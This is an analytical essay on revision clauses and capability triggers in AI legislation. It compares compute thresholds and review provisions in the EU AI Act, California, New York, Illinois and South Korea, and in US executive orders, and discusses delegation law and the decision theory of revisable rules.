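# Capability-triggered revision clauses in AI law and whether they work

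## What a revision clause is and what it means for one to work

A revision clause is the part of a law that specifies who must reconsider or change the law, when, and by what procedure. American legislators have attached such clauses to rules on air quality, unemployment benefits and medical spending. More recently, legislators in Europe and the United States have begun adding them to AI laws.

Legislators include revision clauses in AI laws because AI changes faster than statutes do. An AI law has to define which systems it covers, usually with a numerical threshold. In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden set one at 10^26 operations, counting the computation used to train a model. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to do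 so, in February 2025. California and New York have since put the same figure into statute, and the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 81 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

An outdated threshold can be wrong in two ways, which Arnold and Bernardo (2025) describe in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report to California's governor. Large models may turn out to be harmless but still carry the full set of duties, or smaller models may become dangerous but carry none. Both errors can occur at once.

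Legislatures are slow to correct such errors. In *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, Kamin (2017) writes that the US Congress tends to make one large change and then leave it alone for years, because its agenda is crowded, a bill can be blocked at many points, and parties that would both gain from a deal often fail to reach one. Kamin calls the result "policy drift", in which the law stays the same while conditions change, until it works against most people's interests. In 1983, for instance, Congress passed a reform that its designers expected to keep Social Security, the public pension system, solvent for at least seventy-five years. By 2016 the system's trustees expected the fund to run out in 2034, and Congress had not responded.

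### The five parts of a clause

Every revision clause has five parts, even if its drafters did not consider each one: a condition, a measure of whether the condition holds, a body that decides, an action that follows, and a default, which is what happens under the law if nobody acts.

> If an AI model on public sale can carry out a cyber-attack on a power grid without expert help (defined as scoring at least 50 per cent on the National Cyber Test), the AI Agency shall review the threshold in section 4 within six months, and either amend it or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged. Until the Agency does so, the threshold stays as it is.

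The condition is the ability to attack a power grid. The measure is the test score, which is an imperfect guide to that ability because a model might pass the test and fail against a real grid, or the reverse. The Agency decides, and the action is a review followed by an amendment or a statement of reasons. The default, given in the last sentence, is that the old rule continues.

The clause's last sentence sets the default, which is what happens if the Agency makes no decision. A default can continue the rule, end it, tighten it or loosen it, and the choice affects whether developers want a quick decision. If section 4 lapsed after six months without a decision, developers who disliked the rule would have reason to hope for delay. If the threshold instead fell by half, which would bring more models under the law, the same developers would press the Agency to decide quickly.

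Another flaw in the invented clause is that nobody has a duty to run the test. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss foundation, uses the term "planned adaptive regulation" only for rules that combine an early commitment to periodic re-evaluation with a systematic effort to gather the information the re-evaluation will need. The invented clause lacks the second of these.

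Arnold and Bernardo also point out that companies fear sudden changes, that legislators fear an agency will stretch a law on extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots, and that the agency may lack the staff to do the work. They would therefore add a fixed timetable, a list of the evidence to consider, a competent and properly funded body to make the updates, and a purpose clause that limits any new threshold to, say, the most advanced models of the day.

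### Reviews, sunsets and triggers

A calendar review falls due on a set date, however much the technology has changed. California chose this form for its frontier AI law, whose definitions are due for reassessment every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comment on them. The difficulty is choosing the interval. The computation used to build the largest models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, the largest models would use four times as much computation at each yearly review as at the last, or 256 times as much if reviews were four years apart. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends quarterly or half-yearly updates for this reason.

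A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Constitution similarly bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. According to the Cato Institute, most major provisions of a draft US federal AI bill would expire under sunset clauses. Kamin classes expiry as a "loud alarm", a change in the law so unwelcome that Congress has to attend to it. A "soft alarm" only produces information, such as a report an agency must send to Congress. Some sunset clauses are not alarms, because the legislators who wrote them wanted the law to end.

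A capability trigger is an event-based condition about what AI systems can do. Once met, it requires a review or changes a legal duty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists possible conditions, including sophisticated deception, operation outside set bounds without human direction, and advanced ability in biology or chemistry. The invented clause above uses a capability trigger to require a review.

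If the trigger changes the rule without any new decision by an official or a legislature, it is also self-executing. For example, the US Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, automatically extends unemployment benefits in any state where the unemployment rate passes set levels. Before that, Congress passed a new law in each recession, which led to delays and disputes. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany argues for AI legislation that works the same way, with duties that grow automatically as models become more capable. One of his examples is a rule that once models reach a chosen benchmark, they may not be trained on material about human behavioural weaknesses.

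Kamin also favors automatic adjustment but acknowledges its limits. Legislators have to settle both the measure and the response in advance, and a formula can only respond to the kinds of information its drafters foresaw. In his example, a carbon tax formula can raise the rate when emissions run too high, but it can't incorporate new research on how strongly temperatures respond to emissions. The same limit would apply to AI law. A formula could lower a threshold each year as training methods improve, but it could not account for a discovery that some class of large models is harmless.

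A law can also stay current by defining its scope relative to the state of the art. The EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as the leading models improve, but somebody still has to establish which models are the most advanced and which others match them.

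### Why AI laws count computation

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold base it on the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than measuring capability directly. This compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training uses data to repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, which are a very large set of numbers, and the FLOP count is the total arithmetic this takes.

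This total is easily confused with a computer's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (604,800 seconds). Ten thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed.

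Nobody worries about arithmetic as such. Heim and Koessler defend the measure on six grounds:

- it rises with capability and so, roughly, with risk;
- it is cheap to calculate;
- a developer who cuts it to escape the law generally gets a weaker model;
- developers can estimate it before training starts, when no capability test is possible;
- outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets;
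- it tracks cost, which keeps small firms out of scope.

By one estimate, the computing for a final training run costs about $70 million at 10^26 operations, compared with $7 million at 10^25. Outside checking may be possible, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying the figures that companies report.

Computation is linked to risk indirectly. More computation correlates with lower loss, which is the model's error on its training task. Lower loss correlates with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler accept that computation is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and base most decisions about safety measures on tests of capability.

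The proxy also weakens with time. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. A model can also do more calculation when it answers a question, by reasoning at length or sampling many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does this extra calculation. Arnold and Bernardo do not think this makes the proxy useless, because when two models do the same amount of calculation to answer a question, the one with more training still tends to do better.

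A clause that requires officials to keep a threshold "up to date" leaves open whether they should raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since dangerous abilities become available with less computation. But as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms with fewer resources for compliance, which is a reason to raise it. Evidence that models just above the threshold pose little risk is another reason to raise it.

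### When a clause has worked

A revision clause has worked when five things happen in order: someone notices that the clause's condition has been met or its date has arrived; the responsible body completes the review on time; the review recommends a change; whoever has the power to make the change adopts it; and the change matches the evidence in direction and size.

Many cases can drop out along the chain even when no single step looks hopeless. The invented figures below follow 100 occasions on which a clause fell due, and each share applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

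| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 0.9 | 90 |
| The review happens on time | 0.6 | 54 |
| The review recommends a change | 0.3 | 16 |
| The change becomes law | 0.5 | 8 |

The product, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, is 0.081, or about 8 per cent. The fifth link would reduce it further if some of those eight changes went against the evidence.

Studies of real clauses seldom follow the whole chain and usually report one of two rates. The firing rate is the share of cases in which officials acted on a trigger or review that had fallen due. In the example it is 54 per cent if late reviews count as failures, and higher if they count as successes. The revision rate is the share of completed reviews that led to a changed rule, here 8 out of 54, or 15 per cent. Either rate can mislead without the other. A clause with a firing rate of 10 per cent and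 a revision rate of 80 per cent would also lead to a changed rule in only 8 per cent of cases.

Whether 8 per cent counts as failure depends on how often the rule needed changing. Losses at the other links are faults, but a review that recommends no change may be right. Suppose change was warranted in 30 of the 100 cases, spread evenly, and the reviewers identified it correctly every time. A perfect clause would then have changed the rule 30 times, so this one made 27 per cent of the warranted changes. If change was instead warranted in 60 cases, the reviewers missed half of those that reached them. The revision rate is 15 per cent in both situations.

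Kamin gives respectable reasons for leaving a law alone. Most legislators may prefer the old rule's new effect, or changing the rule may do more harm to people who planned around it than the change is worth. He gives less weight to the idea that inaction is the cautious choice. A grant fixed in dollars loses value with inflation, so leaving the figure alone changes the policy. The effect of a threshold fixed in FLOP changes in much the same way when the price of computation falls.

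Reviewers may also leave a rule unchanged for less respectable reasons. At the conference that IRGC reports on, Kenneth Oye of MIT observed that established firms prefer the rules they grew up under and suspect that any revision will make rules stricter. Regulators dislike reopening standards they fought hard to get, and worry that frequent changes will look arbitrary. So "no change" may reflect sound judgment or reluctance, and the count alone can't distinguish them. That takes the reasons the reviewers gave or an independent reading of the same evidence.

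Even that is open to argument in the case of American health spending. A 2003 law requires an official warning when general tax revenue is set to cover 45 per cent or more of the cost of Medicare, the health programme for older people. The trigger fired every year from 2007 to 2013, but Congress passed nothing in direct response. Kamin agrees with critics, however, that the 45 per cent line had little meaning, and if they were right, ignoring it did no great harm.

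A high revision rate needs the same scrutiny. Some rules would have changed without any clause, and officials may complete a review only when they have already decided to act. A change can also go the wrong way because of capture, which means that a rule or review is steered away from its public purpose and towards the interests of those it regulates. Every earlier link can hold in such a case, and the change will still be counted as a success. Evidence that the industry liked the result is not enough to show capture.

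## What the clauses in AI law say

The EU AI Act has more provisions for its own revision than any other AI law. They are spread over four articles and deal less with the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the most important number for frontier models, than with the list of risky uses.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51* (2024), a general-purpose model carries extra duties on systemic risk if benchmarks or other suitable technical methods show that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To avoid testing every model, the article presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, but can argue that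 their model is an exception. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above the threshold by June 2025.

Under the article's third paragraph, the revision clause, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' ministers) objects. "Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when the duty arises. The clause sets no date and doesn't require the Commission to give reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. As the previous section explained,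 these support opposite changes to the threshold, so they don't settle whether it should rise or fall.

A deadline would have made the duty in Article 51 easier to enforce. An EU regulation on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty. Article 51 has no deadline, so a government suing over it would first have to prove that a new threshold had become necessary. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August 2027, but it leaves Article 51 unchanged.

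Article 7 covers the Act's other main boundary, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The list has eight areas, including employment, education and border control, each with particular uses. The Commission may add a use by delegated act if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. It may remove a use that no longer poses significant risk if doing so doesn't lower overall protection. The Commission compares risks using eleven criteria. One is how far a system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it, which is close to a capability. Most of the others concern the people affected: how many there are, how dependent they are on the result, and whether the harm can be undone.

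The Commission can't add a ninth area this way, and it can't touch the Act's list of prohibited practices. Both need new legislation.

Article 97 sets the terms on which the Commission holds all these powers. They run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before a period ends. Either institution can revoke a power at any time. A new delegated act takes effect if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A compute threshold adopted by the Commission can therefore take effect without a vote in either institution, so any delay will be in getting the Commission to start.

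Article 112 of the EU AI Act contains the dated reviews. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether Annex III and the list of prohibited practices need amendment, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to add new areas to Annex III, among other matters. It must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary".

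The yearly assessment does not include the compute threshold. The first scheduled review broad enough to cover it is due in August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force. At the growth rate given earlier, the largest training runs would by then use about a thousand times as much computation as they did in August 2024.

### The American states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a review devoted to its definitions. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three of them by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The three are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department has to take five things into account:

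- thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them;
- how simple it is to determine who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three criteria favor a compute threshold over a capability test because they match advantages Heim and Koessler see in counting compute. So even if the Department concluded that a capability-based definition would track danger better, it could still find it hard to recommend one. The criterion on federal law may matter even more. If Congress adopted its own threshold, the Department would have to follow it unless doing so conflicted with the purposes of the California law.

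The Department sends its report to the Legislature, which is not required to vote on it. An earlier version of the bill would have let a state official update a definition by regulation. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, gives no end date for the series of reports.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Starting in 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must issue an annual report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any" (New York State Senate, 2026). This clause is broader than California's because it covers the whole statute, but it sets no criteria, and a report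 with no recommendations would satisfy it.

Unlike California's Department, the New York office may adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. But the rulemaking section doesn't mention the compute threshold, and New York's courts have read such general grants of power narrowly. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a health council had issued under a broad mandate, because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office would have an even weaker case for changing the 10^26 threshold, because the legislature chose that figure itself.

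Illinois followed with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the state's emergency management agency to report by 1 January 2029 and yearly after that, again with "recommended updates to this Act, if any". A separate bill closer to California's version, the General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have directed a state department to review definitions and standards, but the Senate sent it back to committee in May.

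A third Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have stopped applying without a further vote if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Drafters of AI bills can evidently write self-executing triggers, but this one depended on another government's actions, which are much easier to observe than a model's abilities.

The state laws require developers to write their own capability thresholds. In New York, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and describes the safeguards that follow from its assessments. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new capability can therefore change what a company is legally required to do. But the company chooses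 the threshold, runs or commissions the test, and may amend the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days. California and Illinois have similar provisions.

### South Korea and the federal orders

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce risks when the computation used to train a system passes a threshold set by presidential decree, currently 10^26 floating-point operations. The government can change the threshold by amending the decree, without going back to the National Assembly, but the article that imposes the duty doesn't specify when it should.

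President Biden's Executive Order 14110 took a similar approach in 2023. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported to the government, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". Until the Secretary issued a definition, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was a rough way to account for the risk that even small biological models might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to update the definition.

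California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than any of the state laws that followed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year by regulation, and the old one would have stayed in force if the agency was late. The agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. By the estimate given earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a model just over the compute threshold would have fallen outside the law because it cost too little.

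A federal order of June 2026 has the clearest capability condition. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), it gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation. But the framework for covered models is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a summary on Mondaq. Because the process is classified, the government may also be able to widen or narrow the scope of its review without telling the public, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out.

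### The clauses compared

| Clause | Condition | Measure | Who decides | Action | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 51(1) | Model has high-impact capabilities | Benchmarks and other indicators; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Commission, if it designates a model | Systemic-risk duties apply | Presumption alone operates |
| EU AI Act, Art. 51(3) | Thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art | None fixed | Commission, subject to objection | Delegated act changes thresholds | 10^25 continues |
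| EU AI Act, Art. 7 | A use is as risky as those listed, or no longer risky | Eleven criteria | Commission, subject to objection | Delegated act changes the list | List continues |
| EU AI Act, Art. 112 | Date: yearly or every three or four years | Method left to the AI Office | Commission reports; legislators decide | Findings, and proposals "if necessary" | Act continues |
| California SB 53 | Date: yearly from 2027 | Five criteria | Department recommends; Legislature decides | Report on three definitions | Definitions continue |
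| New York RAISE Act | Date: yearly from 2028 | None | Office recommends; legislature decides | Report, with updates "if any" | Act continues |
| Illinois SB 315 | Date: yearly from 2029 | None | Agency recommends; legislature decides | Report, with updates "if any" | Act continues |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | None stated | Training computation | Government | Amended decree | 10^26 continues |
| US order of June 2026 | Advanced cyber capability | Classified benchmark | NSA director | Designation; voluntary framework | Model is not covered |
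| US Order 14110 (revoked) | "As needed" | Technical conditions | Secretary of Commerce | New reporting thresholds | Interim figures continue |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Date: yearly from 2027 | Training computation | State agency | Regulation resets the figure | Old figure continues |

AI revision clauses are more varied than those in the state laws alone. Excluding the revoked order and the vetoed bill, four of the nine clauses require reviews on a fixed schedule, and only California's is limited to definitions. Three others, in the EU and South Korea, give a government body a standing power to change the rule, with no set date.

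A new capability hardly ever changes a legal duty by itself. The main exception on paper is Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, under which a model with high-impact capabilities is subject to the duties whether or not the Commission has designated it. In practice, a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would have to report itself based on tests that the Act doesn't name. The American order of June 2026 includes a government test but imposes no duty, while the state laws impose duties but let developers write the capability conditions themselves.

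Under all nine clauses, the existing rule stays in force unchanged while officials deliberate, and it continues if nobody acts. A developer that is content with the current threshold therefore loses nothing if a review is late.

### How far a legislature can delegate

A legislature that wants a threshold to change without another vote can delegate that power only within constitutional limits. In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets these limits. A law may let the Commission supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements", and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The rules on revocation and objection in Article 97 of the AI Act come from the same treaty article.

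The treaty doesn't define "essential". In a 2012 case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that political choices belong to the legislature, including rules that interfere seriously with fundamental rights. The Commission could probably raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25, since Parliament and the Council expressly provided for amendments. Raising it until almost no model was covered would be easier to challenge, because it would come close to repealing the chapter. The Commission couldn't use its power over thresholds to create a duty for models that had gained a new ability. These limits wouldn't have stopped the legislators from writing an automatic formula into Article 51, because the Commission would then have had no choice to make and so no delegated power to misuse.

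American federal law leaves more room for capability triggers than one might expect. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter duty-free, but required the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose tariffs on American products were unequal and unreasonable. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court rejected importers' objection that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. It reasoned that Congress had already set the duties that would follow, and that the President was a "mere agent of the law-making department" who determined whether the event triggering them had occurred.

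*J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) allowed more discretion. A 1922 law let the President raise or lower a tariff by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad. President Coolidge used the law to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Court upheld the law because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. The Court kept that test in a 6–3 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

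A federal statute that imposes certain duties once an official finds that AI models can do X would closely resemble the law in *Field*. Even Justice Gorsuch, who wants stricter limits on delegation, accepted in a 2019 dissent that Congress may make a rule depend on executive fact-finding. A clause that let an agency update a threshold "as needed" would rely on *Hampton* instead, and its drafters would be wise to state the purpose of the updates. A trigger tied to a private company's benchmark would be riskier than either, because the company could change the law by changing its test, and the Court has objected since *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) to giving private firms power over their competitors.

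These cases bind Congress, not the states. California's courts apply a similar rule, and in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968) the state's supreme court found no unlawful delegation in a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in one city to pay in Los Angeles. So the weakness of SB 53's clause was a political choice that the California constitution did not require.

### Proposals closer to a capability trigger

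Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for federal legislation, on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the closest to a capability trigger. A company that has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

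The trigger here is a jump in capability, and it could be self-executing, meaning that the duty to wait would begin without an official decision. The outline doesn't give a measure of "significantly greater", and developers would have an interest in describing each new model as a modest improvement. The default also favors developers, since the wait ends on schedule unless the agency extends it. Anthropic has said it will adopt its own 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

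Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain and makes what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. For the 14-day version, the estimated delay is about two weeks. Lifland wants stricter rules than Amodei does but raises a serious objection to capability triggers, which is that decisions about which models to block will involve disputed judgment calls whatever the procedure. Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research than block models at capability thresholds.

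In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier (2026) propose using capability triggers for a different purpose, to delay a rule until compliance is cheap. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work that regulation creates, such as running safety evaluations and filing reports. Under their "automatability triggers", a law would take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI. Their proposal would let supporters of regulation enact a law while addressing opponents' concerns about its cost.

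Their worked example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported, without authorization, the parameters of certain dangerous models. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computation to train and that make a person without advanced training 50 per cent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Testing for that now takes human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed that:

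- could tell whether a model was covered, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent each;
- was available to all regulated firms on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

All the numbers are placeholders, but this clause is far more complete than anything in the table. It has a condition, a measure, a named official and a definite action. It is not self-executing, because the law takes effect only if the Secretary makes the determination.

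The error rates would be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, an evaluator would need to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and have it catch every one. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much AI reduces compliance costs, and that a malicious developer could use the automated test as a training signal to build the kind of model the test was meant to detect.

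They also accept that the trigger could fire too late, if models learn to help with pathogens before they learn to check each other for it. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on whether one fears early or late regulation more. For some rules, the trigger would be no use, because automation can make paperwork cheaper but can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law. O'Keefe and Frazier's example is a compulsory six-month delay before a company may distribute its most advanced models, and Amodei's waiting period is a rule of the same type.

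## What theory predicts about temporary and conditional rules

The case for revisable rules starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can redirect it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

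Legislators who regulate a technology early know little about its effects, but if they wait, they have to overcome entrenched interests. Revision clauses are usually defended as a response to this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, because they let legislators write a rule early and correct it later.

### Ignorance, interests and the option to revise

There is good evidence for the first premise. US agencies have long had to forecast the effects of major rules before adopting them. Several studies have checked these forecasts against what happened, and Wiener and Ribeiro report in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* that fewer than half of the forecasts came within 25 per cent of the actual figure. Some were too high and others too low. Industry overstated its costs, and analysts assumed that technology would not change or misjudged how many firms would comply. However, there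 are few such studies, and the rules they cover may not be typical.

It is less clear whether ignorance makes the first rule too strict or too weak. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that people tend to overestimate newly recognized risks, especially vivid ones, and that politicians often can't resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act without committing the country to a policy made in a panic. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that people also underreact. They discount evidence against what they already believe, hold on to benefits they already have, and care too little about distant losses. The decades-long fights to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes fit Kysar's account better. If early AI rules are too weak for the same reasons, letting them expire would make things worse.

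Interests form around rules as well as technologies. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University gave an example at a conference that IRGC reports on. When engineers knew little about casting metal parts, regulators made manufacturers add metal as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still there.

The second premise counts against the conclusion, because if entrenched interests can block a late rule, they can presumably block a late revision too. A revision clause helps only if, while those interests are still weak, it settles who must decide, by when, on what evidence, or what happens if they don't decide.

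### Staged decisions

Gersen's article is the fullest analysis of how much a clause can settle in advance. Its starting point is that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if Congress does nothing. Congress can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, so neither label determines how long a law lasts.

Gersen shows that temporary laws don't necessarily take more political effort than permanent ones, even though Congress has to pass them repeatedly. A temporary law is probably easier to pass the first time. It is also easier to defend before it expires, because opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in year two of a three-year law. The extra effort comes at expiry, when supporters need a new majority. The total effort could be higher or lower than for a permanent law, but some of the work clearly moves to a later legislature.

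That later legislature also loses some control of its agenda. In a 1992 study that Gersen cites, about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs faced significant constraints because statutes were about to expire. This helps supporters of revision, because an expiry date gets an ageing law onto a crowded agenda.

The second decision can also draw on more information than the first. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a new company in stages so they can abandon it if the results are poor. The benefit is largest when the first decision is likely to be wrong. When it is likely to be right, an expiry date mostly gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

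Legislators may also ignore what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring.

Reviews may also fail because nobody has decided what they are for. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the institutions that do the reviewing and three goals: checking that a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning how to regulate better. An agency may know its own rule best, but as Wiener and Ribeiro point out, it may hesitate to cast doubt on its own past analysis. California's five criteria for reviewing its AI definitions serve the first two goals but not the third, because none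 covers whether earlier forecasts of risk proved correct.

Bennear and Wiener's earlier work on adaptive regulation also separates automatic updating, in which a formula changes the rule, from discretionary updating, in which officials look at the evidence and decide. Kysar (2019) makes a similar distinction in *Dynamic Legislation* and prefers automatic updating where Congress knows enough to write the formula. Sunset clauses and threatened penalties only prompt a legislature to act, and whatever blocked agreement the first time may still block it.

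### When waiting is worth the risk

A small example shows how much depends on whether revision works. Suppose a legislature can adopt a strict rule now at a cost of 8, or wait. If it waits, there is a probability of 0.2 that a danger emerges and causes a loss of 100, unless the legislature revises the law in time. Call the probability that the revision works q. The expected cost of waiting is then

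0.2 × 100 × (1 − q) = 20(1 − q).

Waiting is better only if the loss from waiting is below 8, so q must exceed 0.6. If q is 0.9, that loss is 2, and the option to revise reduces the legislature's loss by 6. If q is 0.5, the loss from waiting is 10, and the legislature should adopt the strict rule now.

A q of 0.6 is hard to reach. If revision takes four steps that are equally likely to succeed, each must succeed about 88 per cent of the time. The invented clause in the first section, which produced 27 per cent of the warranted changes, would have an expected cost of 14.6.

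The break-even point depends on the other numbers too. If the probability of danger were 0.05, waiting would cost at most 5 and would be better even with no chance of revision. At 0.4, waiting would be better only if q exceeded 0.8. The example also leaves out the cost of a strict rule adopted late. If that cost is still 8, the break-even point rises from 0.6 to about 0.65.

The strict rule may be revisable as well. Suppose its cost falls evenly over two periods, 4 in each, and the legislature will reliably repeal it after the first if no danger has appeared. Its expected cost is then 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, and waiting is better only if q exceeds 0.76. The option to revise therefore favors whichever starting rule is easier to correct, and is not in itself a reason to start with a light one.

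Later sections examine the record of sunset clauses, ordered reviews and older numerical limits. That record is only indirect evidence about q, the chance of success when a real danger has appeared, because most studies give an average over all reviews. The chance may be higher than that average, since crises have often prompted governments to change their rules. But a revision comes too late if the crisis that prompts it is the loss it was meant to prevent.

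### Objections to revisable rules

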